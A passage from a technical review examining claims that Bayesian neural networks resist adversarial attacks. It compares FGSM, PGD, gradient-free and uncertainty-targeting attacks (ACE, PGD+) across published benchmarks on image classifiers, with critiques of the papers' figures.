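| Network and attack | Accuracy reported in 2020 | Accuracy in the re-run |
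|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

On clean images, the re-run networks had accuracies of 95.9 percent (HMC) and 97.4 percent (variational inference). The columns may not be strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues give no limit beside these figures, but they describe the corrected PGD attack with a limit of 0.3, three times the original, and they used 40 PGD steps instead of 15. Part of the drop may therefore come from a stronger attack rather than the corrections.

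The 2020 results themselves gave grounds for suspicion. Carbone and colleagues found that changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction lowered the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0 percent, which was more damage than FGSM did. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts. But gradients that cancel over 250 samples leave a small remainder at almost every pixel, and FGSM would turn that remainder into a full step of 0.1, so it should have done about as much harm as random signs. Accuracy under FGSM stayed at the level of clean images, which suggests that many gradients were exactly zero, so that FGSM returned the images unchanged. This fits the rounding problem that Feng and colleagues found in the code.

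The same problem may explain another of the 2020 findings. Across more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate HMC networks also changed their predictions less under FGSM, while ordinary networks showed the opposite pattern. Carbone and colleagues expected this, since accurate networks come closer to the zero loss that the theorem assumes. But accurate networks also tend to have larger logits, which can make the gradient round to zero and the network look robust.

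Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem. Their objection is that it doesn't seem to account for what happens in networks of finite size.

Bortolussi and colleagues report lower accuracies in a 2024 revision of their paper than they did in 2020. The networks had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the limit was again 0.1. Accuracy under FGSM was 87.6 percent for HMC, 62.3 percent for variational inference and 37.6 percent for ordinary training. Under PGD, it was 86.4, 50.8 and 33.4 percent. HMC kept a large lead under both attacks, although its accuracy on clean images was only 91.4 percent, against 98.4 percent for ordinary training. The attack formula in the revision still averages the gradients, which is the weaker attack.

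Bortolussi and colleagues published the journal version online on 22 April 2024, days before *Attacking Bayes* appeared, so the revision is not a reply to the criticism. It still concludes that Bayesian networks can be accurate and robust to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

### Attacks that don't use gradients

If gradients mislead the attacker, a search that ignores them should do better. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this with three methods, two of which still use some kind of gradient. The first estimates the gradient numerically, by changing the input slightly and watching the averaged prediction. The second trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one and attacks the imitation. The third is a genetic algorithm, which works as follows:

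1. Draw a set of random perturbations within the limit.
2. Add each to the image and score it by the loss of the Bayesian network's prediction.
3. Pick random pairs and keep the higher-scoring member of each.
4. Combine the survivors to make new perturbations, and change some of them at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds and return the perturbation with the highest score.

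On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1, HMC networks kept about 95 percent accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm was up to 40 percent more effective than PGD, and attacking the imitation network was also clearly more effective. Numerical gradients did no better than PGD. On FashionMNIST, with a limit of 0.05, the genetic algorithm was up to 30 percent more effective than PGD against HMC networks.

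The advantage shrank for rougher approximations of the posterior. One of these methods fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training, and PGD alone reduced its accuracy on MNIST to about 10 percent. On FashionMNIST, PGD was slightly better than the genetic algorithm against every method except HMC. Yuan and colleagues interpret this pattern as support for the theorem, because gradients were least useful to the attacker where the posterior was approximated most accurately.

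Their results prove that adversarial examples existed near many images on which PGD had failed, but they are weaker evidence about why it failed. PGD took only five steps, and a gradient attack that does worse than random search or a transfer attack is a standard sign of gradient masking, whether from true cancellation or from rounding. The re-run of the 2020 experiments makes rounding a serious possibility here too, although Feng and colleagues didn't examine this code.

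Bortolussi and colleagues also attacked their networks using numerical gradients and found Bayesian networks more robust than ordinary ones, with HMC the most robust. They present this as evidence that Bayesian networks resist gradient-free attacks. But the attack estimates the same gradient that, according to the theorem, will vanish, so it can fail for the same reason as FGSM. The genetic algorithm is a more independent test, and it found errors that both FGSM and the numerical-gradient attack had missed.

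## Accuracy and detection under corrected attacks

Besides correcting earlier code, Feng and colleagues trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked them using the loss of the averaged prediction. One FGSM step removed most of the networks' accuracy, but the networks were still visibly uncertain about many of the images they got wrong. Forty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to almost zero and made most of the networks more certain about attacked images than about clean ones.

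### The benchmark

The benchmark covers HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space inference (FSVI) on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. Feng and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-18 for all three data sets. HMC needs too much computation for ResNet-18, so it has no CIFAR-10 results. The white-box attacks used ten weight samples per step, and each prediction averaged 100 samples.

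The HMC network is a rough reference. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 MNIST images. They discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100. They took 20 steps per draw, whereas Izmailov and colleagues took 70,248 on their larger network. The appendix of *Attacking Bayes* reports about 96 percent accuracy on clean digits for the HMC network, but the results table reports 99.3 percent. The main text gives the network's size as 100,000 weights, but the layers listed in the appendix add up to more than 400,000. It is therefore unclear whether HMC and the other methods used the same network.

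### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent. The MNIST and FashionMNIST rows are for the small network, and the CIFAR-10 rows are for ResNet-18.

| Data set | Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 |
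| MNIST | Ordinary network | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 93.0 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 92.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 92.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary network | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 94.8 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
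| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

Making a network Bayesian did not consistently protect it, even against the single-step FGSM attack. On MNIST, only FSVI did better than the ordinary network, and Bayes by Backprop's accuracy fell well below the 10 percent expected from random guessing. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary network did better than all four Bayesian ones, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than all three Bayesian networks.

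The architecture mattered as much as the inference method. FSVI kept 41.9 percent accuracy on MNIST with the small network but only 6.5 percent with ResNet-18. (For dropout, the paper gives identical FGSM figures for the two architectures on MNIST, probably a copying slip.)

The differences nearly disappear under PGD. FSVI's accuracy on MNIST drops from 41.9 percent under FGSM, which takes one large step, to 0.6 percent under PGD, which takes 40 smaller steps with the same limit on the total change. Harmful perturbations therefore existed for almost every image, and FGSM missed many of them. FSVI's apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 also arose because FGSM missed harmful perturbations.

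The few percent of accuracy that remain on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 may come from images that the networks misclassified before the attack, rather than from resistance. The remaining accuracy is close to each network's error rate on clean images. With FSVI on CIFAR-10, for example, the network got 6.5 percent of clean images wrong and 5.2 percent of attacked images right. An attack that moves each image away from the class the network predicts, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend, would produce this pattern, because it pushes a misclassified image away from the wrong class and sometimes into the right one. Feng and colleagues say they used the predicted class this way in PGD+, their stronger attack on detectors. They had not tuned their attacks to bring accuracy to zero but believe this is possible.

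At smaller limits, accuracy varied a great deal with the random seed and with training settings such as the prior variance and the learning rate. Over the range tested, Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones. At the full limit, the settings made little difference because every network failed.

Feng and colleagues credit a 2021 doctoral thesis by Arno Blaas as the first work to report negative evidence on the robustness of Bayesian neural networks. The thesis found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Two other papers from 2021 claimed some robustness for variational networks, but neither had released code that Feng and colleagues could check.

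### Average selective accuracy

For the detection test, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the ones with the highest total uncertainty. Let $A(r)$ be the accuracy on the images that remain after rejecting the most uncertain $r$ percent. Average selective accuracy is the mean of this over rejection rates from 0 to 99 percent:

$$\text{ASA} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=0}^{99} A(r)$$

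If half the images are clean and half are attacked, and the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, accuracy starts at 50 percent and stays there under random rejection. Once half the images have been rejected, accuracy is 100 percent if the detector rejected only attacked images and zero if it rejected only clean ones.

A perfect detector scores about 84.7 and a completely fooled one about 15.3, not the 87.5 and 12.5 that Feng and colleagues give. Their figures assume that accuracy changes linearly until half the images have been rejected, but it follows a curve. After a perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the images, 50 of every 75 that remain are clean, so accuracy is 67 percent rather than 75.

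The reference values also change if the network still classifies some attacked images correctly, as often happens under FGSM. If $a$ is the accuracy on the whole mixture before any rejection, the scores are approximately

$$\text{random} = a, \qquad \text{ideal} = a(1 - \ln a), \qquad \text{worst} = a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

With FSVI on MNIST, accuracy is 99.3 percent on the clean half and 41.9 percent on the FGSM half, so $a$ is 0.706. Rejecting images at random would therefore score 70.6, and a perfect detector would score 95.2.

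### Detection after one step and after forty

The next table covers the same networks as before. The random and ideal scores for FGSM come from these formulas and the accuracies above. For PGD, these scores are about 50 and 84 in every row.

| Data set | Method | FGSM, random | FGSM, actual | FGSM, ideal | PGD, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 60.4 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 63.2 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 54.8 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 24.6 |
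| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 50.9 | 75.0 | 85.3 | 35.3 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 70.6 | 88.5 | 95.2 | 38.8 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 62.6 | 76.2 | 91.9 | 47.7 |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 55.7 | 75.3 | 88.3 | 31.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 53.3 | 62.0 | 86.8 | 30.7 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 58.3 | 69.6 | 89.7 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 60.3 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 22.9 |
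| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 66.0 | 82.4 | 93.4 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 68.7 | 85.2 | 94.5 | 20.8 |

Every network did better than random rejection under FGSM. On MNIST, HMC and dropout scored about 86 percent of the way from the random score to the ideal one. FSVI and Bayes by Backprop scored 73 and 70 percent of the way, so FSVI's score of 88.5, the highest in the table, comes in large part from the images it still classified correctly. Uncertainty was less useful on the other two data sets, where the networks scored between 26 and 64 percent of the way.

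Detection is far worse under PGD, which takes repeated steps, than under the single-step FGSM. Ten of the eleven PGD scores are below 50, so a system that rejects uncertain images would usually do better by rejecting images at random. Dropout's score on MNIST falls from 83.3 under FGSM to 24.6 under PGD. On CIFAR-10, all three methods score about 20 under PGD, close to the minimum.

Feng and colleagues also report the average negative log-probability of the correct class on the images kept. A uniform prediction over ten classes would give 2.30. Dropout on MNIST had 1.70 under FGSM and 10.42 under PGD. The PGD figure corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.00003 for the correct class. Under PGD, the networks were almost certain of a wrong class on the images kept.

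PGD did this without using the uncertainty, since it was designed only to raise the loss. FGSM takes a single step that isn't directed towards a region where the network is confident, whereas PGD keeps taking steps after the image is misclassified, like the longer attack that lowered dropout variance in Feinman and colleagues' experiment. Attacks that target the uncertainty directly, such as PGD+, can lower it further.

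HMC doesn't fit the paper's summary, which describes all the methods as "coming quite close to the idealized minimum". HMC's PGD score is 63.2 on MNIST, well above random, and 47.7 on FashionMNIST, about the same as random. The summary is accurate for CIFAR-10, where nobody tested HMC, and for dropout on MNIST, but less accurate for the other two approximations on MNIST.

HMC may have done better because it approximates the posterior more closely. It may also have done better because its MNIST network was trained on only a sixth of the training images, and a network with less data should be less certain. That network was also less confident on clean digits. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger HMC networks would behave. Either way, 63.2 is a poor score for a detector when the ideal is about 84.

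Random noise was much less harmful than either attack. When Feng and colleagues replaced the attacked half with images containing Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit, every network in the table scored at least 97.9. ResNet-18 did worse on noisy MNIST digits. With dropout, its average negative log-probability was 2.34 on the mixture with noise and 1.60 on the mixture with FGSM images, so it could be confidently wrong even without an attacker.

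The detection table does not include an ordinary network. The FGSM scores therefore show that total uncertainty is useful for detecting attacks, but not that averaging over weights makes it useful, since the softmax entropy of an ordinary network might also rise after a one-step attack. Feng and colleagues found no evidence that epistemic uncertainty works better than total uncertainty, and used only total uncertainty. They ran the detection test at the standard perturbation limits and suggest testing weaker perturbations in future work.

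### Two earlier evaluations

Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, reported a much better result for sampling. They sampled networks with SGLD and attacked them with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD, with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded significantly less often than against an ordinary network, and averaging predictions over more samples lowered the success rate further. They concluded that the sampled networks have "excellent robustness".

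However, Vadera and colleagues used the weaker version of the attack, which averages the sampled networks' separate loss gradients. The loss takes the logarithm after averaging the predictions, so they were wrong to state that this method follows directly from the formula for the averaged prediction. The mistake probably weakened PGD the most.

They chose this method because an attacker can process one network at a time without storing the whole ensemble. The correct gradient can be computed the same way. Because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, the attacker can add each network's gradient of the correct class's probability, $\nabla_x p_i$, to a running total and flip the sign of the total at the end.

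Vadera and colleagues also used distillation, training a single ordinary network to imitate the average of the sampled ones. The averaging mistake cannot occur with a single network, and this one was only marginally more robust than a network trained in the usual way. They suggest that distillation fails to capture the posterior's predictions away from the training data. The sampled networks may instead have been less robust than they appeared. Rerunning the attack with the correct gradient could show which explanation is right.

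Galinkin (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, compared networks with and without Monte Carlo dropout under two attacks that only submit images and observe the answers, without access to the model's gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original by random steps, discarding any step that makes the network classify it correctly. The hop-skip-jump attack is similar but uses the discarded steps to estimate a gradient. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

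| Network | Hop-skip-jump, ordinary | Hop-skip-jump, dropout | Boundary, ordinary | Boundary, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 58% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 64% | 66% | 70% | 62% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 60% | 71% | 57% |

According to the abstract, Bayesian networks are "at least as robust" as ordinary ones, but the results section describes the two as about equally vulnerable. Attacks succeeded less often against dropout in seven of the eight comparisons. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so chance alone could explain most of the individual differences, though probably not the overall pattern.

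Even if the difference is real, the dropout networks may not have fewer adversarial examples. If dropout stays on while the attacker submits images, the network can classify the same image near a class boundary differently on different tries. Both attacks use these classifications to determine the next step, so the randomness can send the search in the wrong direction. Galinkin ran neither FGSM nor PGD and did not measure uncertainty on the altered images. His results are therefore compatible with the complete failure that Feng and colleagues found under PGD.

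### Evaluations from 2025

In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-18 that classifies face videos as real or fake and has an independent Gaussian distribution over each weight. On fakes from five generators, the attack reduced its average accuracy from 94.4 percent to 0.9 percent. Random guessing between the two classes would score about 50 percent, so the attack reversed nearly every decision.

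Kose and colleagues describe the attack as a simple generator of adversarial images that used a ResNet-18 detector as its "black-box attack model". If that was an ordinary ResNet-18, this was a remarkably successful transfer attack. The Bayesian detector would have been an easy target, because its training started from the weights of an ordinary pretrained network and gave each weight a small spread. They recommend extra checks whenever a detector is uncertain, but they don't report the detector's uncertainty on the attacked images, so the experiment doesn't show whether those checks would have caught the images.

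Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*. They trained a ResNet-50 on simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and kept dropout on before the last layer. For one grenade image, the variance across 100 passes was 0.222 before any attack. FGSM raised it to 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 as $\epsilon$ grew from 0.001 to 0.05. PGD raised it to 2.454 at $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 5.614 at 0.03. The network misclassified the image under each of these attacks.

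These figures seem to contradict the benchmark, in which PGD lowered the uncertainty. But they can't be variances of class probabilities. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, and the sum of the variances over four classes is at most 0.75. Lekhak and colleagues must have computed the variance of values on another scale, most likely the logits.

The variance of the logits can rise while the prediction becomes more certain. With dropout at a rate of 0.1 before the last layer, the variance of a logit is

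$$\text{Var}[z] = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2$$

where $h_j$ are the inputs to that layer and $w_j$ are its weights. Doubling every $h_j$ doubles the average logits (apart from any constant term) and quadruples their variance. If the gap between two logits grows from 4 to 8, for instance, the probability of the leading class rises from 0.98 to 0.9997, even though the logits vary more than before. An attack that pushes an image deep into the wrong class could therefore raise this score while lowering the entropy that Feng and colleagues used.

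This might make the variance of the logits a useful warning sign, but the study doesn't test that or report a detection rate. One correctly classified noisy training image had a variance of 0.839, higher than that of any of the three FGSM images, so a threshold low enough to flag those three would also flag that image. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that other attacks may not raise the variance.

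*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines dropout entropy with several other scores to decide when to reject the predictions of a classifier that distinguishes real images from AI-generated ones. The system rejected about 61 percent of the successful FGSM and PGD attacks, while using only the uncertainty of a Gaussian process rejected up to 80 percent.

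These rates are informative only when compared with the share of correct predictions that the same rule rejects. On unaltered images from the generator used in training, the combined score with a ResNet-50 rejected about a third of the correct predictions. If the same threshold applied to the attacked images, a rejection rate of 61 percent is a modest improvement on that. Dropout entropy alone rejected 74 percent of the correctly classified natural images and 84 percent of the AI-generated ones, so it would have caught most attacks by rejecting most images. The Gaussian process rejected only 4 and 2 percent, respectively, which makes it a much more promising signal here. However, it is not a Bayesian neural network, and Grosse and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can exploit the uncertainty of a Gaussian process.

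Some recent work still accepts good results under FGSM as evidence of robustness. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares an ordinary network, a Bayesian one, an ensemble and a "random-set" network, which assigns belief to sets of classes instead of single classes. It says that the random-set network "circumvents the FGSM attack" because its accuracy stays consistent at higher values of $\epsilon$. But accuracy that doesn't fall as $\epsilon$ grows is a reason to suspect that the gradients used in the attack are misleading. The belief that Bayesian networks are more robust has also persisted despite the benchmark. A table in the 2025 paper by Sheinkman and Wade lists them as "less sensitive" to adversarial attacks than ordinary networks.

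## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate

FGSM and PGD raise a classifier's loss, and any effect on its uncertainty is a by-product. An attacker who knows that a system rejects uncertain inputs can also target the uncertainty score.

### The gradient of the uncertainty

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the predictive mean. The averaged class probabilities $\bar p_c$ depend smoothly enough on the pixels for backpropagation to work, and so does their entropy. Its gradient is

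$$\nabla_x H = -\sum_c \log \bar p_c\,\nabla_x \bar p_c$$

(Differentiating each term also gives a $-\nabla_x \bar p_c$, but these cancel because the probabilities always add up to one.) The attacker can then take the usual gradient-sign step:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x H)$$

This lowers the uncertainty, and a plus sign in front of $\epsilon$ raises it. Neither version needs the correct class.

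With two classes, a step that lowers the entropy is the same as a targeted FGSM step towards the class that the network already predicts. If $p$ is the probability of that class, the gradient of the entropy is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}\,\nabla_x p$. The logarithm is negative because $p$ is above one half, so lowering the entropy means raising $p$. If the prediction is correct, the attack only makes the network more confident in it. To do harm, the attacker must start from an image that the network gets wrong, or change the prediction first.

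An attacker may try to make a wrong answer look certain, so that the system accepts it, or to make a good input look doubtful, so that the system rejects it or sends it for unnecessary human review. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls these over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. Both also work against conformal prediction, which expresses doubt by returning a larger set of possible classes. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes attacks that make the set leave out the true class and others that make it too large to be useful.

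### Confident errors built on a Gaussian process

Grosse and colleagues wrote the first aim as an optimisation problem. They looked for the shortest change $\delta$, in Euclidean length, that met two conditions:

1. The classifier gives the wrong class a confidence above 0.95.
2. Its uncertainty is no higher than it was on the original input.

They solved this problem on a Gaussian process classifier trained on 750 examples, because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network is much less smooth. Each task had two classes: spam and ordinary email, one of two pairs of MNIST digits, or one of two pairs of FashionMNIST items.

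The attack always succeeded, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at around 0.948. Grosse and colleagues also ran it without the second condition, which keeps the uncertainty low. On these tasks, the condition barely affected the average size of the change, which was 0.029 without it and 0.030 with it for the digits 3 and 8, and 0.053 either way for 1 and 9.

They then gave the same examples to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to make them. On clean inputs, the network was mostly confident when right and uncertain when wrong. The same was true on adversarial examples made on an ordinary network with an attack by Carlini and Wagner. But it misclassified many of the examples from the Gaussian process with high confidence and low uncertainty, and it was uncertain about some that it classified correctly.

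Grosse and colleagues concluded that confidence and uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence because different Bayesian models learn similar features for them. Their evidence is narrow because they tested small two-class problems and plotted histograms instead of reporting how many examples a given threshold would catch. But the attacker needed no access to the Bayesian network. In a 2022 talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse repeated that Bayesian uncertainty is easy to fool once the attacker adapts the optimisation to it.

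### Changing the uncertainty but not the label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, left every prediction as it was and attacked only the confidence. Their method, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), takes one gradient-sign step:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence score with respect to the pixels, and take its sign.
2. If the network classifies the image correctly, step in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it classifies the image wrongly, step in the direction that raises it.
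3. Check that the predicted class is still the same. If it has changed, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times.
4. If no step size works, return the original image.

Halving the step keeps the attack from overshooting. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has a logit of 2, which gives an entropy of 0.37 nats. If a full step lowered the logit by 5, to −3, the network would choose the wrong class with an entropy of 0.19, so the attack would have lowered the uncertainty it was meant to raise. Halving the step twice would lower the logit only to 0.75, which keeps the prediction correct and raises the entropy to 0.63.

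The attack doesn't change accuracy, so monitoring only the overall error rate won't reveal it. It does harm when a system keeps only its most confident answers. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate on the images kept, averaged over every possible share of images to keep. For EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier with 77.7 percent accuracy, this average rose from 6.9 to 55.3 percent when the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.005. The highest possible value at that accuracy is 55.8 percent, which would require the classifier to be more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. If a user had kept the most confident fifth of the answers, almost all of them would have been wrong.

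This classifier used ordinary softmax confidence, but Monte Carlo dropout did no better. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a direct attack, which used the gradient of the dropout score, and an indirect attack, which used the softmax confidence of a single pass with dropout switched off. The table gives the average error rate on the images kept, again with a limit of 0.005.

| Network | Uncertainty score | No attack | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
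|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy, 30 passes | 9.5% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance, 10 passes | 12.0% | 45.3% | 62.4% |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 30 passes | 8.6% | 43.4% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 10 passes | 8.7% | 52.1% | 40.8% |
| VGG16 | Variance, 10 passes | 11.2% | 41.5% | 56.6% |

The highest possible values are about 64 percent for MobileNetV2 and 62 percent for VGG16. The variance score measures epistemic uncertainty, so that part is as easy to attack as the total. In four of the five rows, the indirect attack did more damage even though it ignored dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that softmax confidence gives more direct control over the distance to the class boundary. Feng and colleagues' strongest attack on the cats-and-dogs detector also started with dropout switched off.

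A larger limit sometimes made the attack less effective. With the variance score on MobileNetV2, the indirect attack brought the average error to 62.4 percent at a limit of 0.005 but only 44.5 percent at 0.05. As with FGSM, one large step can overshoot, and Galil and El-Yaniv expected an iterative version to fix this.

Attackers without access to the network did less damage, but still a considerable amount. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the perturbations on ten ResNet-50 networks and queried the target only for its predicted labels. With perturbations limited to 0.005, the average error of MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes rose from 9.5 to 21.3 percent.

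ACE's weakness is its second step, which requires the attacker to know whether each prediction is correct. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that the attacker may have another accurate model to supply the labels, or may not need them. As an example of the second case, they describe a lender that grants a loan only when its model predicts repayment with high confidence. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender can raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject", whether or not the prediction is correct.

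It is unclear which kind of uncertainty estimate best resists such attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles of separately trained networks were harder to attack than a single network, and that larger ensembles were harder to attack than smaller ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) ranks ensembles the least robust of the methods it tested and dropout the most robust, but describes its results as preliminary. These findings need not conflict, since Galil and El-Yaniv did not compare dropout and ensembles on the same architecture. According to both papers, an attacker can manipulate the uncertainty estimates of either method.

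### PGD+

Feng and colleagues wanted an attack that makes the network wrong and certain at once, without needing true labels. PGD+ has two stages:

1. Take 40 PGD steps away from the class that the network predicts for the original image.
2. From there, take 40 more steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction, keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

In their trials this worked better than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone, or than steps on a weighted sum of the two goals. With two classes, a weighted sum is inefficient because the goals conflict while the network still classifies the image correctly. Raising the loss requires lowering the probability of the correct class, but lowering the entropy requires raising it. Once the image crosses the decision boundary, both goals require lowering that probability.

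The table gives average selective accuracy on an equal mix of clean and PGD+ images, with the score under plain PGD in brackets. Random rejection would score about 50, and a completely fooled detector about 15.

| Data set | HMC | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayes by Backprop | FSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.2 (63.2) | 27.3 (24.6) | 20.3 (35.3) | 17.5 (38.8) |
| FashionMNIST | 41.3 (47.7) | 28.9 (31.9) | 24.9 (30.7) | 24.2 (30.9) |
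| CIFAR-10 | – | 19.7 (22.9) | 19.9 (19.8) | 20.1 (20.8) |

Plain PGD had only partly fooled Bayes by Backprop and FSVI on MNIST, and the second stage made the largest difference there. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD had left little room for improvement.

For dropout on MNIST, PGD+ lowered detection performance slightly less than plain PGD did. Feng and colleagues write that PGD+ lowers it further and don't discuss this exception. The 2.7-point gap isn't much larger than the variation they report for the two scores (1.2 and 1.8), so it may be due to chance. HMC's score on MNIST stayed above 50 even under PGD+, so rejecting uncertain images still helped there, though far less than under FGSM. Other work has since used PGD+ as a test, including *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), which uses it alongside an attack that maximises entropy.

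### Hiding images from another data set

A more ordinary use of a Bayesian network's uncertainty is to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. For example, a digit classifier should not assign a digit to a photograph of a shoe. Researchers call this task semantic shift detection, and it is one of the tasks on which Bayesian methods have performed best.

Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary test images and foreign ones. The foreign images were clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for FashionMNIST and photographed house numbers for CIFAR-10. Any answer to a foreign image counts as wrong, so the attacker can lower the uncertainty without first changing the prediction. They attacked only the foreign images, within the usual limits. The table gives average selective accuracy.

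| Data set | Method | No attack | One step (FGSM) | 40 steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 75.3 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
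| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 76.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

Without an attack, the MNIST networks detected clothing almost perfectly. Forty attack steps lowered HMC's score to slightly below that of random rejection and the other three methods' scores to between 15 and 20. The CIFAR-10 networks reached the minimum score, so they were more certain about nearly every house number than about the animals and vehicles they had learned to recognise.

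Four of the eleven one-step scores in Feng and colleagues' table are below 50, which means the detector did worse than chance, although they describe the one-step attack as too weak to cause this. The score for FSVI on FashionMNIST fell to 28.9. On CIFAR-10, one step had little effect, even though 40 steps within the same limit fooled the networks completely.

Others had already broken detectors that used non-Bayesian networks, ensembles or Gaussian processes to spot foreign inputs. Feng and colleagues say nobody before them had tried this kind of attack on Bayesian neural networks.

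### Steering the whole prediction

Arce and colleagues generalised these attacks, so that the attacker can choose what the Bayesian model should predict and how certain it should be. In the first version, the attacker picks any quantity $g(x,y)$ that depends on the input and the outcome, and a target value $G^*$ for its average under the model's predictions. Writing $\mu(x')$ for that average at the altered input, the attacker minimises

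$$J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2, \qquad \nabla J = 2\,(\mu(x') - G^*)^\top\,\nabla \mu(x')$$

Both factors of the gradient are averages over the posterior. Arce and colleagues estimate them from independent sets of samples, because using the same set for both would bias their product. In the second version, the attacker chooses an entire target distribution over outcomes and minimises the KL divergence between it and the model's prediction.

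One of their examples is a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The agency predicts quality using a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units, and $g$ is the winery's profit. With honest measurements, the expected profit was about 1.4. A change to the measurements with Euclidean length 0.5 raised it to the target of 3. In another run, the attacker aimed for twice the predicted quality and four times the variance. A change of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

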